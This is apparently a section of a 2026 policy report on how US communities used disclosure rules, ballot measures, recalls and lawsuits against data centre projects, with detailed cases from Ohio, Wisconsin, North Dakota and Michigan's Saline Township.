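### Why California cities wanted more than disclosure

Oakland and San Francisco adopted moratoriums in October despite the new laws. Ortiz (2026) reported that communities across California were signalling that disclosure wasn't enough. The laws were too new for this to show that reporting fails in practice. But a city that learns how much water a data centre would use may still have no legal way to refuse the project, whereas a moratorium stops approvals immediately. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if governments use the time to gather data and improve transparency.

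Published figures may not be reliable. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) examined three Illinois projects and found that public records alone couldn't verify their water or power use. Projected water use for a campus in Yorkville went from 500,000 gallons a day to 310,000, then 350,000, and finally 42,500 after a switch to air cooling. The city will penalise the campus if it uses more than 71,400 gallons in a day. In DeKalb, the city itself reads the meter at Meta's data centre, which provides better evidence than a developer's projection.

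A project can also go ahead after full disclosure. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data centre and posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and final contract online. Michigan Public reported that residents still worry about water, noise and tax incentives. The data centre is under construction, as is the one in Boyce that officials negotiated in secret.

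Disclosure mostly helps residents use other tactics, so its timing matters as much as its content. In Boyce, the local board approved the deal in April, the state announced it in May, and residents got a town hall in June. The Georgia workshop report recommends that developers file a public notice of intent, with an impact report, well before any zoning or permit application, and hold community meetings 60 to 120 days before local hearings. Such a rule would probably have helped Festus residents more than the emails they received after the rezoning, though the council could still have voted yes.

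## Ballot measures and elections

Residents can use elections against a data centre by voting on the project or a rule that covers it, by replacing the officials who decide, or by threatening to do either. Direct votes had the most one-sided results in 2026. Voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 local data centre measures they decided by 3 November. But most of those measures restrict future projects or only express an opinion, and the number of named projects that a vote clearly ended is much smaller.

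### The 41 measures of 3 November

Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centres in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of them. The measures were in 10 states, with 21 in Ohio. The results are unofficial until counties certify them, though most of the Ohio margins were too wide for late ballots to change the outcome.

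News reports gave other totals. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported nearly 40 measures, and Teale (2026), in *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, reported more than 40. Both are reasonable ways to round 41. The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), republished from the Ohio Capital Journal, gives 47. That figure comes from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which shows the year's earlier votes alongside the November ones. The total of 47 is probably the 41 November votes plus the six earlier ones.

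The table sorts the 41 measures by legal effect, using Bonatesta's descriptions.

| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, often only on large data centres | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Rezoning, permitted land use or negotiating terms | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Voters refused permission |
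| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
| New zoning or financial guarantees | 3 | Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory question | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | Voters opposed data centres |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Only 17 of the 41 measures were bans, and nine had no legal force, so Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters outside North Dakota either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters backed a measure that merely requires large data centres to provide a financial guarantee if they want certain tax incentives.

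Some less dramatic measures could still matter a lot. Two measures in Adams County, Ohio, introduced zoning in areas that had none, so a developer there may now need a rezoning, which officials can refuse. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them, so they weren't simply voting yes to everything. But these 40 wins for opponents don't show that data centres would lose almost everywhere. Citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures in Ballotpedia's September count (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*), and people are more likely to collect signatures in towns where they expect to win.

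Organised campaigning also helps explain the number of measures in Ohio. Conserve Ohio, a campaign for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 MW, helped local leaders draft many of the questions, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). Several towns therefore voted on nearly the same text.

### Why Harwood voted the other way

The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected an amendment to the city charter by 325 votes to 105. The amendment would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved certain large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

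The vote did not approve a data centre, despite that headline. The city council had rezoned 320 acres for Applied Digital in September 2025, a month after the project became public. Construction was continuing a year later, when KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026) appeared. The amendment would not have affected the existing 280 MW project.

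Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the new requirements would also have applied to other businesses and would have been "financially burdensome to a city our size". The regional chamber of commerce joined a coalition of residents to pay for mailers against the amendment. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for it, also blamed a rewritten ballot summary for the defeat because it made the proposal sound more burdensome. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), he said he would probably have voted no himself if he had known only the summary.

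It's hard to say which of these mattered most. Construction had already started, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure in a similar situation. The cost argument and the organised campaign are more likely explanations. Harwood residents were also voting on more paperwork for a very small city, which is less appealing than a ban.

### Port Washington's vote in April

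On 7 April 2026, Port Washington, a lakeside town of about 12,000 people north of Milwaukee, held what appears to have been the country's first anti-data centre referendum (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371 (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*).

The measure now requires Port Washington to get voters' approval before it creates a tax incremental district with a base value or project costs of $10 million or more. Creating such a district lets a city pay upfront for roads, pipes or developer incentives and recover the money from the extra property tax that the development generates.

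Vantage Data Centers was already building a 1.3 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in the town, and city leaders had offered incentives to attract it. The campus is due to open in 2028, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*. Construction Owners' *Wisconsin vote targets data centers* reports that the referendum does not halt construction. Organisers had missed the chance to vote on that project's incentives, so they secured a vote on incentives for the next.

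Even for future projects, the rule is weaker than a ban, because a rich company with the right zoning and electricity supply could build without a new tax district. The rule also covers other large developments that need such a district, including factories and housing, which may be why business groups challenged it in court.

Christine Le Jeune, founder of the local group Great Lakes Neighbors United, said the Port Washington vote was something "other communities can look to". Ballotpedia knew of only five local measures that spring, but by November it had counted at least 50 for the year. The vote might have encouraged some of them, but people elsewhere were already petitioning. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, had filed their signatures in March. That timing also casts doubt on the explanation from the policy-tracking firm MultiState, which links the spread of ballot measures to the Maine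 governor's veto of a moratorium in late April.

Janesville, another Wisconsin city, adopted a stronger version in November. Viridian Partners had proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW campus on the city-owned site of a former General Motors plant. Under the new rule, voters must approve any development there that costs more than $450 million. If they reject a plan, the next one needs another referendum, according to Ballotpedia. Viridian can still pursue its proposal, but it would now need approval from voters as well as the council.

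### From petition to ban in Trenton, Ohio

In the summer of 2026, two large data centre projects were in dispute in Trenton, a small city in south-west Ohio. The property company Prologis was building a data centre inside the city. Amazon Web Services wanted to build a campus on land outside it, and the city planned to annex 601 acres for the project.

Trenton residents petitioned for a charter amendment to ban data centres above 25 MW. On 3 August the council refused to put it on the ballot, saying the petition had too few signatures. The dispute was over the meaning of "elector", which affected how many signatures the petition needed, according to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026).

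The petitioners asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials carry out a legal duty. About four weeks later, the court ruled unanimously for them. It found "clear and convincing evidence that the council disregarded applicable law", according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). The court also ordered a special election within 120 days of the petition's certification if the measure missed the November ballot, so the council couldn't avoid a vote by delaying.

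Madison Township objected to Trenton's request to annex land for a hyperscale data center, WVXU's *Madison Township rejects Trenton’s effort to annex land for hyperscale data center* (2026) reported in August. The objection required the Butler County commissioners to hold a public hearing before deciding. Trenton then withdrew its request and the hearing was canceled, according to Knobel's *Public hearing canceled after Trenton withdraws annexation petition* (2026).

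The township's objection may have contributed to the withdrawal, but a county official had said a city can correct problems in an annexation petition. The approaching vote gave Trenton a stronger reason to wait. If the ban passed, it would apply to any land the city annexed, so annexation would no longer help Amazon.

Voters approved the ban on 3 November. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reported that the result blocked the annexation plan and left the future of the Prologis site uncertain. Local news outlets disagree about whether the ban applies to that site. Prologis has a good argument that it doesn't, because it had already started building and probably has vested rights.

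Amazon could still try to build on the same land without annexation. Halloran (2026), in *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center*, reported in September that Amazon might apply through the townships if Trenton banned large data centres. Madison Township doesn't control its own zoning, so its officials may have little power to refuse. The vote ended the plan that depended on annexation, but Trenton could still end up next to a large data centre that pays the city no property tax and isn't bound by its conditions. Tucson ran a similar risk when it refused to annex the site of Project Blue.

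### Which votes stopped a named project

The strongest evidence that a ballot measure can block a project comes from Oregon, a city near Toledo, Ohio, where Vantage had proposed a data centre. Voters banned data centres above 25 MW, with 60.7% in favour. Vantage then said that "the referendum outcome means this opportunity will not move forward as proposed", according to a local television report quoted in AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026). Developers rarely give residents' actions as their reason for leaving, as Vantage did here. Vantage's wording doesn't rule out a smaller project or another site, but the company can't build the same project in the city while the ban stands.

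The case of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, is nearly as clear. Smartland Energy had proposed a 150 MW gas plant that would sell its power to a data centre on the neighbouring land. Voters banned data centres within the city, with nearly 77% in favour. Two days later, Smartland thanked the community on Facebook and said it respected the outcome, though it didn't explicitly abandon the plan. The project might have failed even without the vote, because Smartland had not chosen a company to run the data centre, and the data centre would still have needed the city's approval.

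In August, about 90% of voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, voted to overturn the rezoning for a $1 billion data centre (WEMU, *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning*, 2026). The township board had approved the rezoning a year earlier. This type of referendum works much like a denial, except that voters decide after the board has approved the rezoning.

The other results had less certain effects:

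| Place | Vote | Project at the time | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban above 25 MW | Meta had signed development and utility agreements | Unclear whether the ban applies |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban above 25 MW | Amazon had a planned site | City studying the legal effect |
| Pataskala, Ohio | Ban above 25 MW | City council had already refused Aligned Data Centers | Aligned's court challenge was unresolved |
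| Ashville, Ohio | Negotiating terms rejected | EdgeConneX was negotiating with the village | Village lost its agreed terms for the talks |
| Granville, Ohio | Ban above 25 MW | None | Only future projects affected |

Passing a ban doesn't settle which projects it covers. In Sunbury, city officials were still assessing the legal consequences in mid-November while residents demanded that they honour the vote, according to Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026).

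In Pataskala, the council's refusal came before the ban and better explains why Aligned wasn't building. Council members all cited the company's failure to give details about its power supply, according to The Reporting Project's *Pataskala residents cheer city council vote to reject site plan*. Aligned couldn't provide those details because a state board would decide on the power after the city had approved the site. A court might find the council's reason unfair. The ban could then matter as a second obstacle, although Aligned would probably argue that it had applied for approval before the ban.

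Granville passed its ban with 82.45% of the vote, the largest majority among the eight Ohio towns that banned data centres above 25 MW. Nobody had proposed a data centre there, and the organisers called the measure largely symbolic. A large majority shows how unpopular data centres are, but it doesn't make a ban more effective.

#### Wilmington's two projects

Wilmington, Ohio, had two separate proposals that are easy to confuse. Amazon planned a $4 billion data centre on 471 acres, and WYSU (2025) reported that the council was considering a 30-year tax abatement for it. In February 2026 the council rezoned four nearby parcels, totalling more than 545 acres, from residential to light industrial use. According to WHIO, this land was for another company, Ardent Technologies. WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site* reported that both planning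 officials and residents had opposed the rezoning.

Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the second rezoning and filed 1,529. In November roughly 80% of voters rejected all four changes, so Ardent lost the zoning it needed.

Amazon's site had been rezoned separately and earlier, and that rezoning was not on the ballot. Residents had tried to restrict data centres more generally with another measure, but the Ohio Supreme Court kept it off the ballot (Shakur, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*, September 2026). By late November the city was considering a 20-year agreement to reserve water and sewer capacity for Amazon's campus, and residents were still fighting it (Shakur, *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*, 2026). Their landslide win against the other project three weeks earlier had no direct effect on Amazon's.

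### Why many questions never reach the ballot

Data centre opponents nearly always won once a question was on the ballot, but getting it there could be much harder. Data Center Watch counted 10 proposed measures that had failed to advance by September.

Some petitions failed because they had too few signatures. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 they needed. Others broke a procedural rule or challenged a decision that voters had no right to overturn. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures against a rezoning because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data centre were not subject to a referendum. Residents therefore need to find out which decisions their state and city let them put to a vote, preferably before they start collecting signatures.

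Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organise the Upper Sandusky petition, said that people there already knew about data centres and were worried about them. The main challenge was reaching them in time, which may be harder across a whole state. Conserve Ohio's constitutional amendment needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July to reach the 2026 ballot, and its first attempt collected about 70,000, according to AIStockWire. The group now says it has 130,000 and is aiming for November 2027.

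A petition can change what officials do even if no referendum is held. In Mason, Michigan, residents submitted 700 signatures against a data centre ordinance that they considered too weak, and the city council voted 4–2 to repeal it. The mayor explained that waiting for a referendum would have suspended the ordinance for months, whereas the council could repeal it and immediately pass another. The petition did not guarantee that the new ordinance would be stricter.

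Trenton's abandoned annexation is a better example of the threat of a vote affecting a project. So is Monterey Park, California, where HMC StratCap withdrew two months before the vote. In both places officials or the developer had other reasons to retreat, so the threat was probably only one cause. The threat was credible because the ballot question had a definite date and a good chance of passing.

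### Removing the officials who said yes

A recall election lets voters remove an official before their term ends. In Piqua, Ohio, voters recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor, for approving Meta's data centre in November 2025. On the same day, they voted about two to one to ban large data centres. *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (Martinez-Smiley, 2026) described results in Piqua, Urbana and Wilmington as a backlash against both data centres and the politicians who support them.

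The Piqua recall is unusually good evidence that officials can lose their jobs over data centres, because voters in a recall judge one person's record. In an ordinary race, people may vote for a party, a familiar name or the other candidate's tax policy. But the recall came too late to prevent the approval. Meta already had agreements with the city, and new commissioners might be sued for cancelling them.

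Replacing local officials has sometimes ended a local government's support for a data centre. In 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port commissioners who supported a data centre, and the port then dropped the project. In Warrenton, Virginia, the council turned against Amazon's data centre after the 2024 election removed the project's remaining supporters from the council. Both cases suggest that replacing officials can work if a project still needs the local government's cooperation.

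Festus, Missouri, shows that a project is harder to block after a city has committed to it. The council members elected there in April 2026 inherited an annexation, a rezoning and a signed development agreement, so winning the election did not guarantee a new vote on the site.

Removing officials may affect projects elsewhere more than the one that provoked the removal. A council member in a neighbouring town can see what happened in Piqua without knowing anything about Meta's contract. Fear of losing office seems to have influenced the council in Matthews, North Carolina.

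### Whether data centres decided larger races

The ballot measure results encouraged broader claims about the election. In *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, Gearino (2026) called Ohio the epicentre of a movement that had defeated developers around the country. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he canvassed brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time".

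The exit poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Its question combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about AI taking their job could have given the same answer as someone fighting a rezoning. People could also call any number of issues a major factor. The poll doesn't show which candidate the issue helped or how many votes it changed.

In September, Data Center Watch found "limited evidence" that positions on data centres consistently determine election outcomes. The November results could have changed that conclusion, but the races for higher office are hard to use as a test because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Bonatesta reported that by 5 November Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, while Republicans had made no net gains in any chamber. Data centres may have contributed, but a national swing this broad must have had other causes too.

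In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, and Democrats took control of the state House. Abbott had paused new grid connections for data centres three months before the election. Other states also swung to the Democrats, so his defeat doesn't show that voters punished him for welcoming the industry or that the pause was pointless. He might have done even worse without it.

In Ohio, Republicans lost their supermajority in the state House on the same day that 18 communities voted against data centres. The two results may be unrelated, because many Republicans opposed data centres, and a town could ban large ones while supporting the same party as before. Data centres are unpopular with both parties' voters, so the issue is most likely to affect a race where one candidate has approved or defended a project and the other opposes it. In other races, voters may care a great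 deal about data centres but have no reason to switch parties.

Elections for utility commissioner are more directly connected to the issue. In November 2025 Democrats defeated two Republican commissioners in Georgia, which elects its commissioners statewide, after a campaign that focused heavily on electricity bills. Data centres were part of that argument, but customers had also faced several rate increases, so the result can't be attributed to data centres alone. In Georgia's 2026 legislative elections, control of the state House was still undecided two days after polling.

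A new statewide commissioner can't overturn a county's rezoning. For a group trying to stop a particular data centre, winning a local seat is usually more useful than winning a statewide one, provided the project still needs an approval that the local official can refuse.

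## Projects that went ahead despite opposition

Other local groups failed to stop data centres in 2026, sometimes after using the same methods as groups that succeeded. The elected board of Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, rejected a data centre, but the developer sued and the board settled within weeks. The data centre is now under construction.

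### Saline Township, Michigan

Related Digital, a developer launched by the property firm Related Companies, asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland so it could build on 250 of them. The township board refused by four votes to one on 10 September 2025. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the emergency services weren't prepared for it.

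Votes against the projects ended the applications in San Marcos, Texas, and Pinal County, Arizona. In Saline Township, Michigan, Related Digital and the landowners sued two days after the vote. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably keeping out a legitimate land use. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that a Michigan township can do this by having an industrial zoning category but no land in it. Saline had no land in its industrial category, and its map of future land uses proposed none. The developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing".

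The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win, and warned that the landowners would seek damages if the board didn't settle. Tim Bruneau, a resident, said they scared the board by bringing up a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. Township attorney Fred Lucas had called that kind of outcome "rare" but "not impossible".

At the start of October the board met the lawyers in private for more than two hours and then voted 4–1 to settle. Only the supervisor, Jim Marion, voted no, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. At least three of the five members must therefore have voted to refuse the rezoning and later to settle. Lucas said nobody should take the vote as support for the data centre, WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) reported.

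#### What the township got

The settlement became a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Related Digital had offered $9 million in one-time payments, but the board asked for and got $14 million: $8 million for fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for community projects. The judgment also limits noise to 55 decibels, bans evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water, and forbids the developer to enlarge the site. If the data centre's water use dries up neighbours' wells, the developer must pay to fix them.

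Lucas argued that if the township had lost in court, it would have got none of these protections. Bruneau thought the township should have demanded far more or refused to settle, and said the money was "probably a joke for them". The $14 million was 0.2% of the project's announced cost of $7 billion, and the cost has since grown eightfold.

#### Who voted, and on what

Saline's residents never had a vote on the project, and the township board made every local decision. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) incorrectly says that residents voted against it.

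| Date | Who voted | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | Township board | Rezone the land for industry | Refused, 4–1 |
| Early October 2025 | Township board | Settle the lawsuit | Approved, 4–1 |
| 18 December 2025 | State utility regulators | Approve the power contracts | Approved, 3–0 |
| 14 January 2026 | Township board | Rezone for industry, as the court had ordered | Approved |
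| 28 January 2026 | Township board | Return the land to agricultural zoning | Approved, 5–0 |
| 14 July 2026 | Township board | Grant a tax abatement | Approved, on a smaller amount than requested |

Residents asked for a referendum. Lucas told them in November that Michigan voters can challenge a board's decision to approve a rezoning, as voters in Augusta Township were doing, but not a consent judgment, according to The Sun Times News (2025). Saline's residents had fewer options partly because their board had sided with them.

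The January rezoning seemed to give Saline Township residents something to petition against, but the board reversed it two weeks later. The Sun Times News (2026) reported that the board wanted the land to stay agricultural if the data centre ever closed, and that the reversal ended any prospect of a referendum. Construction could continue under the consent judgment with or without the rezoning (ClickOnDetroit, *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum*, 2026).

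A neighbour, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to join the court case, alleging that the township had broken the open-meetings law by agreeing to settle without a public vote. A judge refused to let her intervene, Planet Detroit reported. She and other residents had filed a separate complaint.

#### The power contracts

The data centre needs 1.4 GW of power, roughly as much as a million homes use. The electricity company DTE Energy asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two contracts with a subsidiary of Oracle, the technology company that will use the site. DTE wanted a decision without a trial-like hearing, known as a contested case.

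The Michigan Public Service Commission received more than 5,500 public comments, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application* (2025). The commission approved the contracts unanimously, with conditions meant to protect other customers, Government Technology reported.

Attorney General Dana Nessel has appealed the Michigan Public Service Commission's approval and wants the court to order a full hearing. In August she argued that DTE had altered the conditions on cost coverage and left out the cost of new transmission, and that the contracts were still heavily redacted, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval* (2026). A hearing could change who pays for the power, but it would probably not stop the project, because the data centre had already been under construction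 for months by August.

#### Groundbreaking and the tax break

In April 2026 Related Digital (2026) announced that it had secured financing for a $16 billion campus, including equity from the investment firm Blackstone. Bridge Michigan reported that Oracle's equipment is expected to cost another $40 billion. At the official groundbreaking on 1 June, Governor Gretchen Whitmer and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the project, which will supply computing power to OpenAI. The board had refused the project and then settled under threat of damages, but OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) describes work "in partnership with the community".

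The township won its most valuable concession after construction had started. A court order required the board to grant a 12-year, 50% tax abatement. The developer wanted it to cover the project's current value of $43 billion, but the board approved it for only $4.8 billion, the value when the two sides made the deal. That appears to cut the tax break from $147 million a year to less than $20 million, according to *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026). The annual difference is about nine times the settlement's one-time payments. One resident still wanted the State Tax Commission to stop the abatement because the township had allegedly skipped required steps, according to *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (Michigan Advance, 2026).

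### Other places where residents lost

In Van Buren Township, near Detroit's main airport, residents spent months opposing a 1 GW Google data centre (Molina, 2026, *Van Buren Township officials approve plans for controversial Google data center campus*). The planning commission approved the final site plan 5–1 on 14 October 2026, after nearly an hour of public comment. By then Google had its state wetland permits and a 20-year power contract (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*). Site plan reviews mostly test a project against written standards, so the project was difficult to stop at this late stage.

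Residents may still have won a quieter data centre. Several commissioners praised Google for working with the township to limit noise. One of them, Medina Atchinson, said that if a data centre had to come, "I personally would want Google". Nessel challenged Google's power contracts too, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026).

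In January 2026, the commissioners of Stokes County, North Carolina, rezoned about 1,845 acres for a hyperscale project despite strong opposition, according to Darbro. Opponents usually have their best chance of stopping a project at the rezoning stage. The commissioners were free to refuse, as the San Marcos council did with another project a month later after a similar outcry.

In Taylor, Texas, five neighbours sued over a 60 MW data centre planned by Blueprint Data Centers. A family had donated the land in 1999 under a deed that said it was "to be held in trust for future use as parkland". Later deeds omitted those words, and the city's economic development corporation sold 53 acres to Blueprint's parent company for $10 million. A judge dismissed the case in October 2025 (*Taylor Press*, "Judge rules in favor of data center"). He or she agreed with Blueprint that the neighbours had no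 standing, or legal right to sue, because the corporation still owned a strip of land 500 to 600 feet wide between their homes and the site. The neighbours appealed.

Da Costa's *Farmer Donates Land for a Park* reports the city's position that zoning law prevents it from rejecting a data centre that complies with the rules. Even if that's right, zoning law did not require the corporation to sell the land, or the city to rebate half of Blueprint's property taxes for ten years. Residents probably had a better chance of influencing those decisions than of winning the lawsuit.

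### How developers and states get past a refusal

#### Lawsuits

In August, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported that developers were turning to the courts after repeated defeats. Their arguments depend on the state and the project's stage.

| Place | Developer's argument | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | The township left no land for industry | Township settled after about three weeks |
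| Hill County, Texas | The county had no power to pass a moratorium | County rescinded it after eight days |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | The project had vested rights before the moratorium | Developer asked the court for an exemption |
| Hood County, Texas | The county missed a deadline, so approval was automatic | Court rejected the claim; developers plan to appeal |

No judge ruled on the developer's claims in either Saline or Hill County. The developer in Hill County sought $100 million in damages and, according to The Texas Tribune, had contracts to buy more than 800 acres. A rural government can't easily risk a judgment that large, even if it thinks it would probably win.

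Hill County's chief elected official, Shane Brassell, still considers the two-week moratorium a success. He said it gave the county time to write its checklist for developers, and that some of the less honest projects "left the county". *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, presents the case to the firm's clients as part of an evolving set of legal strategies for protecting their investments.

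#### Payments and changes to the design

Developers also offer money or a less intrusive project. Oracle and its partners announced $10 million for the local recreation centre at the Saline groundbreaking (Oracle, 2026). Saline is an exception to Gutierrez's claim that benefits negotiated under pressure consistently fail, because the developer agreed to pay more and the project went ahead. However, the lawsuit probably mattered much more than the payments.

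#### Sites that need no new permission

A developer can avoid a hostile vote by choosing a site where the local rules already allow data centres. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, the developers returned to a plan that officials had approved in 2024. In Oldham County, Kentucky, a developer used the approval process for private utilities, which could have let it build anywhere in the county, according to Louisville Public Media (2025).

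Two public institutions, the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, are pressing ahead with a $1.2 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township despite local officials' objections (Gardner, 2026, *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*). The local utility authority had already imposed a one-year halt on new water and sewer services for data centres, so the university may have to find another supply or wait.

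#### Pre-emption

A state can also take the decision away from local government. Mural reports that West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduces local governments' zoning and regulatory powers over data centres and microgrids (small self-contained power systems). In May 2026 New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill. Lobbying a town government can therefore still work in New Hampshire, but opponents in West Virginia may have to persuade the state.

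Timing might explain why West Virginia and New Hampshire had different results, though two states are too few to be sure. West Virginia acted before most of the backlash, while New Hampshire voted in the middle of it.

State politicians can also influence local decisions without passing a law. Hood County rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the Texas attorney general to prevent it. But state politicians don't always side with developers. In July, Governor Greg Abbott said he wanted Texas lawmakers to ban data centres in rural areas like those in East Texas, according to The Texas Tribune.

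The Trump administration treats building data centres as a strategic priority and has signalled that it may ease federal regulations on them. In Congress, a bill introduced in September 2025 would order a study of how data centres affect rural areas. Neither move would take zoning decisions away from counties or townships.

### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

Daniel Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern University, argues that developers who face organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate", according to the university's *Economist Snapshot*. If he is right, many of the projects listed as cancelled in trackers have just moved elsewhere.

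In August 2025, the developer CRG withdrew its application for a data centre on 440 acres in St. Charles, Missouri, after public opposition (KBIA, *Public opposition sinks St. Charles data center plans*, 2025). Late that year it announced a $6 billion data centre on 361 acres in Festus, also near St. Louis, according to Leader Publications. Festus officials had been talking to CRG since at least August, the month it withdrew the St. Charles application.

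This looks like relocation, but CRG may have been pursuing both sites from the start, and it isn't clear that the same company would have used both. Opposition in Festus has at least affected the design. In June 2026, CRG presented a smaller plan with wider setbacks and closed-loop cooling, which reuses water (CRG, 2026).

The developer in Oldham County switched to another property there. One opponent, Oberg, called that a "slight victory" but said the whole county was still at risk without regulation.

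CoStar reported that developers are concentrating on places that offer political support and regulatory certainty, such as Vernon, California, where tenants leased all of a 50 MW data centre before it was finished. In Texas, almost half of planned data centres are outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones. Counties there generally can't refuse them, but rural land is also cheaper, so local opposition probably isn't the only reason for the shift.

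Residents who block one developer's project may later face another developer. Voters in Augusta Township overturned a rezoning in August 2026. By December, Panattoni, the developer of Google's Van Buren site, was exploring a project there, according to Allnutt (2026, *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project*).

The evidence supports the claim that a developer with a customer and financing will usually look for another site. Aldrich's claim is still too broad, because a developer without a tenant may give up, and nobody has tracked a full list of blocked projects to see how many reappeared.

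### Record construction in the same months

Data Center Watch counted 120 projects blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026, but the property services firm CBRE reported record construction in the same six months. Capacity in the largest markets rose to 10.9 GW and vacancy fell to 1.4% (Vincent, 2026). Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in the amount under construction.

These figures don't show that the opposition failed. Most data centres under construction in early 2026 had probably got their local approvals at least a year earlier, so cancellations in 2026 would mainly reduce construction in 2027 and later. Also, CBRE's vacancy rate covers space for rent and probably leaves out campuses that technology companies build for themselves.

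Residents had not reduced the total by then. Lichtenberg reports that the ratings agency Moody's expects six large companies to invest $785 billion in 2026 and considers chip shortages a more urgent constraint than local opposition. Because so little space is available, developers also have a strong reason to replace any site they lose. But Vincent reports that local approvals now rank alongside power and fibre connections as a constraint on where developers build.

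### The case for building them

Building trades unions are among the most consistent supporters of data centres. Their national president, Sean McGarvey, was listed as a speaker at the Saline groundbreaking, according to The Sun Times News (2026). The developers promised 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 jobs on site and 1,500 elsewhere in the county, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). DSA Labor, a socialist labour group, blames data centres for ecological damage and soaring electricity costs, but its *Building the Machine* says they have brought the trades new contracts and investment in apprenticeships.

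Opponents reply that most of these jobs are temporary, and the American Planning Association agrees that data centres usually provide few long-term positions. In Saline, $56 billion of investment would create one permanent on-site job for every $124 million. This is a good argument against treating a data centre as a major employer. It is a weaker argument against the unions' case, because building workers always move from one project to the next and so need a steady supply of projects.

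Local officials often want the tax revenue. The companies behind the Saline project estimate that it will generate $150 million a year in taxes, about 2,000 times as much as the farmland did. Taylor expects about $30 million over a decade from its much smaller data centre, according to *Farmer donates land for a park, city sells it for data center* in Tom's Hardware. Critics object that governments give much of the money back. Michigan exempts qualifying data centres from its 6% sales and use taxes. Dylan Wegela, a state representative who called the Saline project "a complete betrayal of the working class", wants to repeal the exemption.

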